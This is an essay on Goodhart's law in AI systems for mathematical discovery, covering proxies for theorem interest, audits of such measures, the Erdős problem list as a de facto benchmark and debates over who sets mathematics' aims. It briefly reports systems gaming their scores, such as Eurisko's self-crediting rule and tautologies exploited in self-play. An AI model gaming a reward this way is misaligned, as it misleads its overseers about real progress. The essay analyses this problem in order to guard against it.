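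This may not carry over to mathematics. A reward model is a neural network with a fairly narrow range of outputs, whereas a ratio of two lengths has no natural ceiling. The reassuring theorems also assume that error and value are independent, which Kwa and colleagues say seems to be false in practice. The assumption is probably false for the ratio too, since routine computations have little value but very long proofs. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses the problem formally without assuming independence.

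### Four forms of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways optimisation can break the link between a proxy and a goal. They add that these often occur together.

In the regressional form, selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise, as when a candidate with a score of 3.55 has a value of only 1.77. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about AI agents, describes this as the easiest form to correct, using Bayes' rule. In the example above, the correction halves every score, which doesn't change which candidate wins. It can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others. A score of 2 with an error of standard deviation 1 is then better than a score of 4 with an error of standard deviation 3, because the expected values are 1 and 0.4.

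The extremal form occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. In Mathlib, a long proof usually indicates a substantial theorem because contributors leave out pointless computations, but among all provable statements it usually doesn't. The palindrome theorem is an example of this failure. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal failures to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that extremal failures can appear suddenly as a system is scaled up.

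In the causal form, the person applying the measure does something that breaks the relationship. Suppose builders notice that important lemmas have many uses, so they make their prover cite stored lemmas whenever it can. The number of uses rises, but no lemma becomes more important.

The adversarial form involves an agent with different goals. For example, suppose a company trained its system on the theorems that Mathlib's contributors mark as main results, and contributors got credit when the system imitated their theorems. Some contributors would then start marking more of their own theorems as main results.

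The boundaries between the four forms are debatable. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional form doesn't seem to be what Goodhart had in mind. The second objection looks right. Goodhart was describing statistical patterns that break down when people try to use them for control, but in the bell-curve example the pattern holds, since each extra point of score still brings half a point of value. The first objection explains why Eurisko's self-crediting rule and the disguised tautologies in self-play are hard to classify. Both exploited a score, but it is a stretch to call either the work of an agent with its own goals. A designer mainly needs to know which remedy applies, and correcting for noise helps only with the regressional form.

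### An audit for a measure of interest

Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that naively applied metrics can undermine the goal they serve, and that some forms of this problem are unavoidable. Barkeshli and colleagues include independent validation of a system's chosen discoveries among their criteria for automated discovery. Builders could do this validation in five steps, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

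Before running a search, researchers can test the measure by taking theorems that people value and writing several dull variants of each, such as a vacuous version, a special case and a version with an irrelevant condition. They then count how many variants the measure ranks above the originals. If none of 100 variants outranks its original, the true rate for variants of that kind is probably below 3%. But this only tests for failures that somebody has thought of. Gangloff's weights did badly on a type of variant missing from their training data, so whoever tunes the measure should not see every type in advance.

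After the search has run, mathematicians can rate a sample of its top-scoring output without knowing the scores or the source. The sample should also include candidates with middling scores and some published lemmas. If ratings rise with the score and then level off or fall near the top, the search has probably gone beyond the range where the measure works. A sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of missing a fault that affects one result in 100. Raters also have similar training, and they may mark down an unfamiliar idea that would have been worth a month's study.

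The builders can next freeze the measure and compare its rankings with what mathematicians select afterwards. Gangloff did this with additions to Mathlib's lists, and checked theorems whose code had not changed since the cut-off date, to rule out later rewriting having revealed which theorems were selected. This check can't assess a good result that nobody has noticed. It also stops being independent once mathematicians see the rankings. If they read from the top of the list, the top results will collect more citations whatever their quality, and the measure will seem to have predicted those citations.

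Comparing measures that make different errors can reveal problems that are not visible with one. In the bell-curve model, averaging two measures with independent errors raises the expected value of the best of 100 from 1.77 to 2.05. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, it rises only to 1.82, so adding a second language model trained on similar text may help little. Averaging also fails when one error is very large, since a theorem that scores 1,000 on one measure and −2 on the other still averages 499. It is safer to rank the candidates on each measure separately and examine those where the rankings disagree. The palindrome theorem would stand out because it has a high ratio but no use in later proofs. Automatically rejecting every candidate that ranks low on one measure would go too far, because Euclid's theorem on the primes has a short proof and would score badly on the ratio.

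The last check is for drift, because a discovery system builds on its own results and a small bias can grow with every round. Builders can score the same fixed set of theorems in each round and have people rate a random sample of the new output. Rising scores with flat ratings would be a reason to stop, as in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The raters' standards may also drift as they get used to what the system produces, so they should see some items from early rounds again later, under a different label. A system that had found a genuinely new subject would also appear to be drifting, so somebody has to decide whether to stop it.

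### Attention, correctness and delay

These failures tend to do less harm in mathematics than in most other uses of AI. A discovery system with a bad objective mostly wastes people's time, whereas a chatbot with one can give someone harmful advice. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes mathematics as cumulative, since a theorem stays proved once somebody has proved it. A pointless theorem does not make the good ones any less true, and a maintainer can delete it.

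The wasted time could still be considerable. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's release of 6 October covered 372 problems and used about three hours of ordinary computing for each result. If a specialist needed a week to understand each one, reading them all would take more than seven working years. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to do many new things with the ideas in those papers, some of them practical, if and when they understand them. A measure that sends readers to the wrong papers delays that work. These papers at least answered questions that people had asked, whereas a system that sets its own questions could waste far more of mathematicians' time.

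Certified correctness is a bigger advantage, because a discovery system can use a proof checker to establish truth, whereas a reward model has to assess both whether an answer is true and whether it is good. But the checker certifies only the formal statement, which may not match the original problem. Leech and colleagues reported that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean certificate, and that four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Kevin Buzzard later found dozens of formal statements that did not match.

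Optimising for surprise makes mistakes in formal statements more likely to rank highly. Suppose one formal conjecture in 1,000 contains a mistake that makes a surprising claim easy to prove, and one in 100,000 is a true and surprising theorem. A system that selects for surprise would then find 100 mistakes for every real discovery, and the kernel would accept all of them. The certificate therefore removes one source of error only if somebody has read the definitions, and this reading needs to be most careful for the most surprising results.

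Mathematics is the harder case in one respect, because mathematicians may need generations to judge a concept, as they did with the Legendre symbol, whereas chatbot developers can get people's reactions to a new model within days. A discovery system could build many layers of theory on a bad definition before anyone had good evidence against it. It could also discard a good definition without anyone finding out, because most audits examine what a system keeps. Builders could guard against this by storing a random share of the rejected definitions and letting the system develop a few of them. This would take computing time away from candidates that score well, but without it the system would never collect evidence that its measure had rejected something valuable.

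## Deciding who sets the aims

Each of these checks compares a system's output with what mathematicians think. But mathematicians disagree about what they want from mathematics, and the AI companies that run the strongest systems have their own aims. The disagreement mattered less when proofs were hard to find, because there were fewer results to judge. A model can now settle hundreds of open problems in one release, so whoever chooses the problems strongly influences how mathematicians spend their time.

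### How a list became an objective

In practice, the aims come mostly from lists of open problems. Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems in papers and letters, and they stayed scattered until the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in early 2023, mainly for his own use. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, Bloom chose the most sensible version of a problem when Erdős had been ambiguous. He hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure problems and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems". By August 2025 he had nearly 1,000 entries.

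Some Erdős problems are among the hardest questions in mathematics. Others, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, are more like side notes that nobody seriously tackled. Erdős offered prizes ranging from $10 to thousands of dollars for problems he considered important or difficult. A simple count of solved problems doesn't reflect these differences in importance and difficulty.

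AI users started working through the list in late 2025. On Christmas morning, a Cambridge undergraduate posted what he believed was the first solution a language model had found by itself to an open Erdős problem. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked as open on the list. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

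In May another DeepMind team reported solving 9 of 353 open problems for a few hundred dollars each. It had tried only problems that somebody had already written in formal logic, so its choice of Erdős's questions depended partly on convenience. Bloom had not built the site to test AI, but Jared Duker Lichtman, a mathematician at Stanford, told Quanta that AI labs had realised it "could effectively be a benchmark". A lab that wanted to raise its count of solved problems easily would start with the side notes.

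AI has resolved prominent problems as well as minor questions. djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the six months to early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any one year was four. Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI has not relied on them unusually heavily.

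Ranking problems by mentions is a reasonable way to measure progress, because an AI company can't pick which of its successes to count, but it would work less well as an objective. A problem that all 50 specialists in a small field mention once a year gets 50 mentions, while one that only a tenth of the 1,000 people in a large field mention once a year gets 100. Old problems have also had longer to become famous. A system that followed this ranking would mostly work on problems that large fields have discussed for decades.

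Other lists have different judges. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model before the October release and published results on 372 of them, counting 63% of those results as full solutions. Leech and colleagues report that the proofs covered 90 problems from a "top 500" that AI systems had ranked. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a list that sorts open problems into tiers of significance, based on the opinions of mathematicians and especially its editorial board. Tiers keep a side note from counting as much as a major conjecture, but they make the choice of board members more important.

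### What attempts on a problem bring

Mathematicians often value a problem for what people learn by attempting it. In a September Mastodon post, Tao (2026) wrote that mathematicians play down their slow, playful exploration, perhaps to impress funders, and present solving a designated problem as the goal. He called this a "polite fiction" that had worked because human solvers explored anyway. An AI tool aimed at the stated goal has no incentive to explore, so it can solve the problem without producing the insights, collaborations and new questions that people used to gain along the way.

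Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls a small example from when he was about 11. He tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes, and looked at the differences between them:

- cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- differences of those: 12, 18, 24
- and again: 6, 6

Gowers didn't prove the theorem, but he noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row of n! (for cubes, 3 × 2 × 1 = 6). He did not know that Leonhard Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a solved problem can still teach somebody who has not seen the solution. Research suffers more, because specialists usually hear about a solution and lose their reason to try. Noga Alon, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta that he has stopped working on them: "Once AI started to solve them, there is no point anymore."

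Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, explains that counting solutions used to work because progress on one goal of mathematics, such as developing theories, training students or understanding the world, usually brought progress on the others. A hard problem might lead to a new technique, then to a group of people who used it, then to textbooks, so the solution was a good proxy for everything that came with it. Goodhart's law applies once a machine can produce the solution without the rest.

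Tao starts with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible and revises it four times. People send him many false proofs, so he adds that somebody must verify the solutions. A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so he also requires it to be clear. He then adds that other mathematicians must digest and accept it, and finally that they must work it into the standard theory of the field. He warns that even clarity can go too far, because an AI system that polishes a text may remove signs of where the difficulty lies, such as a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma.

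Only part of this goal can go into a training reward. A proof checker can test correctness and a language model can estimate readability, but acceptance depends on other people, and a result may take decades to reach the textbooks. Tao suggests a more immediate test for publication, which is whether the authors can give a clear, expert-level talk about the result. A problem list could likewise keep an entry open until someone can give such a talk.

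### A shortage of good problems

New problems will not automatically replace the solved ones. Tao (2026) compares this to a country that runs out of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. There are infinitely many possible questions, but most, such as those about remote digits of π, are not worth attention. Some connect with nothing else, and others are too easy or too hard for anyone to learn from.

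Difficulty used to help mathematicians find good problems. According to Tao (2026), AI has flattened the difficulty of many areas without leaving a clear boundary between what it can and can't solve, partly because companies don't disclose their failures. He adds that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now trigger a massive AI effort to solve it, which gives people a reason to keep promising directions secret.

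Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes how little work such an effort can take. Somebody finds a problem that a respected mathematician thought worth publicising, pastes it into a chatbot with some encouragement, and waits an hour or two. Anderson calls an open problem list a bullseye painted on a field. If mathematicians respond by hiding their best problems, AI systems that rely on public lists will have only the worse ones to work on.

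### The case for solutions

Solutions can also be worth having for their own sake. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned OpenAI's October release, saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson replied by imagining Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested his bizarre identities. The complaint is also odd because publishing an open problem is normally a way of asking for an answer. A better complaint would be that mathematicians had hoped for more than the answer.

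Sometimes they get more, as with OpenAI's counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which used tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, people had used related techniques on other important problems. Bloom and three colleagues later used such techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The machine's solution produced new methods and new work for people, two of the benefits Tao fears losing.

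Individuals differ as well. AI has made the Erdős problems less rewarding for Alon but more rewarding for Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics. Van Doorn simplifies and generalises language models' ideas, and he has gained collaborators since joining Bloom's site.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that standards of understanding have always changed. No individual can fully absorb the classification of finite simple groups, for example, and he expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI results similarly. This seems right for a few important proofs but less convincing for hundreds at once, particularly if people like Alon have moved on. The value of a machine's solution will probably depend mostly on whether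 anyone studies it.

### What mathematicians want

Nguyen was responding to *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including Tao. They wrote that AI companies harm mathematics by using mathematical problems as a benchmark, and that the companies' goals are "severely misaligned" with those of mathematicians. More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within about a week. However, following mathematicians' goals requires knowing what those goals are.

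Braverman (2026) argues in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* that choosing those goals is part of a mathematician's job. All true theorems are equally true, he says, and most have no direct application, so their significance comes from the value people assign to them. Mathematicians can revise what they reward when proofs become easy to produce, just as appraisers could fairly lower the price of gold if somebody invented alchemy. AI may help them explore and evaluate, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

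That last claim is true almost by definition, but it leaves a lot for machines to do. A system can predict many of mathematicians' choices, and a good prediction may be enough for most steps of a search. Predictions are least reliable for new kinds of mathematics, because people have not yet formed a view of them. People also misjudge value at first, as Douglas Lenat did with the highly divisible numbers his program AM found. If value were only what people assign, it would be hard to explain what he got wrong.

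Braverman also argues that a community can be a credible judge only if plenty of its members are still doing mathematics. If AI results drive people out of a field, the builders of a discovery system lose the judgement they need to keep correcting it.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, concede more to machines. They expect people to still be needed to formulate and rank questions, but accept that AI may eventually do this better too. Mathematics would still have four functions, which are discovering fundamental truths, contributing to human culture, providing tools and developing people's minds. They want mathematicians to care less about owning results and more about stewardship of a shared culture, which includes interpreting what AI finds. Stewards act for others, so on this view engineers and students should also have a say in the aims. An engineer might value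 a slightly better numerical bound that is worthless to a student.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* grew out of a 2025 workshop, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it in 2026. Its values include mathematicians' freedom to shape the direction of their own research. HUN-REN's *Researchers Unite to Promote Responsible Use of AI* highlights the declaration's warning that people may come to prioritise questions because they suit automation rather than because experts judge them significant. DeepMind's choice of formally stated Erdős problems is a small example of this. Harris (2026), who co-wrote the declaration, adds in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* that company publicity distorts the purpose of mathematics, which he takes to be human understanding.

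Timothy Gowers explains in *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* that he attended the workshop but did not sign the declaration, though concrete disagreement was not his main reason. He didn't sign the medallists' declaration either. Thousands of signatures show that a concern is widespread, but a designer should not assume that either text fully describes what mathematicians want.

### Rewards that disagree with values

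Bessis thinks a designer who instead looked at what mathematicians reward would copy a mistake. He distinguishes "official math", the formal system of theorems and proofs, from "secret math", the intuition that lets people create and use it. He writes that the profession gives its best jobs for hard theorems. He gained lasting status by solving a classical problem in his field, but he thinks more highly of his work on definitions, one of which made that solution possible. A system trained on prizes and famous theorems would learn to rank the solution above the definitions.

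Two proposals would change what mathematicians get credit for. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, suggests giving academic credit for new and compelling "motivated explanations", comparable to the credit mathematicians have given for proofs of open problems. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, would give no credit for anything that standard AI tools can reproduce. Suppose a paper poses a question, introduces a definition and proves six lemmas, and a standard AI tool can prove all six once it has the definition. The author would get credit only for the question and the definition, even if they had proved the lemmas by hand.

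Guo's scheme directs credit towards choosing problems and creating concepts, which makes it attractive for judging people. It would be a poor objective for a discovery system, because the same paper would receive less credit whenever AI tools improved, even though its lemmas would be as useful as before. Euclid's theorem on the primes, for example, would receive no credit today.

Guo also points out that mathematics sometimes advances through a framework in which a problem stops being a problem. No list written beforehand can include such a framework. Kasirzadeh (2026), in *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress*, similarly distinguishes two models of progress. In the checklist model, progress consists mainly of solving problems that people have recently designated as major. In the generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends on a continuing negotiation over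 human purposes and experience. If she is right about the second model, no fixed specification will be adequate, and people will need a way to change a system's aims while it is running.

### Ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for people to choose the problems. Somebody then already wants the answer, and the system needs little ability to judge which problems are worth solving. But public lists favour fields with a famous problem-poser and a diligent curator. Erdős's problems are mostly in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, and fields without a similar figure may get much less attention. People also rarely ask for a new concept under this arrangement. Problem-posers could make their lists better objectives by explaining what they hope to learn from a solution.

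If people instead select from machine proposals, they can find questions that nobody had thought to ask. Siemion Fajtlowicz spent half an hour on 92 graph conjectures, or about 20 seconds on each. At that speed, he would need about 35 hours for the 6,522 conjectures left by Pastorek's pipeline, which is manageable once, but a machine could produce another batch every day. A quick look also works best for familiar kinds of statement, and someone judging that fast would probably reject something like the Legendre symbol. Most of the selection also happens before anyone looks, in whatever filter shortens the list.

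A system that adapts to its users needs less of their time. Since mathematicians share much of their taste, a community's past choices are a good starting point. However, adding up those choices favours large fields, as counting mentions does. The system could instead rank each result by the share of specialists in its field who want it, but then somebody must decide what counts as a field, and a field with three specialists could carry as much weight as number theory. Relying on past choices also preserves fashions, such as the exodus from foliations.

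Adapting to one person avoids some of this, because a specialist in an unfashionable area can get help that a system fitted to the community's average taste would not provide. But the person may then see only what the system expects them to like. Their reactions would provide no evidence about anything else, and both the system's suggestions and the person's interests may narrow. Showing each user a few results from outside their predicted taste would reduce this risk and take little of their attention.

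Finally, a system could explore freely and report only a handful of discoveries. This would give it the most room to develop concepts that nobody requested, and people would have little to read. It could work in areas that people have abandoned, although the measure its builders chose might lead it to neglect others. But hardly anyone would know what it had found and not reported. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines an extreme version of this loss of human control, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. He presents this as a story, not a prediction.

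A searchable archive of the unreported results would help. The nine forgotten solutions that DeepMind's team found show that human mathematics already contains results almost nobody remembers, and that AI can recover them when somebody asks the right question. An archive is less useful for new concepts, because people can't search for an idea they don't have, so the system would still need to choose a few concepts to explain.

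A company might combine these arrangements by spending most of its computing on problems that people choose and reserving fixed amounts for small fields and free exploration. The reserved amounts should not depend on current demand, or unfashionable areas would lose them first. Mathematicians could help set the shares, but they would need to know what the company has already tried. OpenAI's model produced no published result on more than 3,600 of the roughly 4,000 problems it received. A public record of failed attempts like these would show mathematicians where hard problems remain and which fields nobody had asked the model about.
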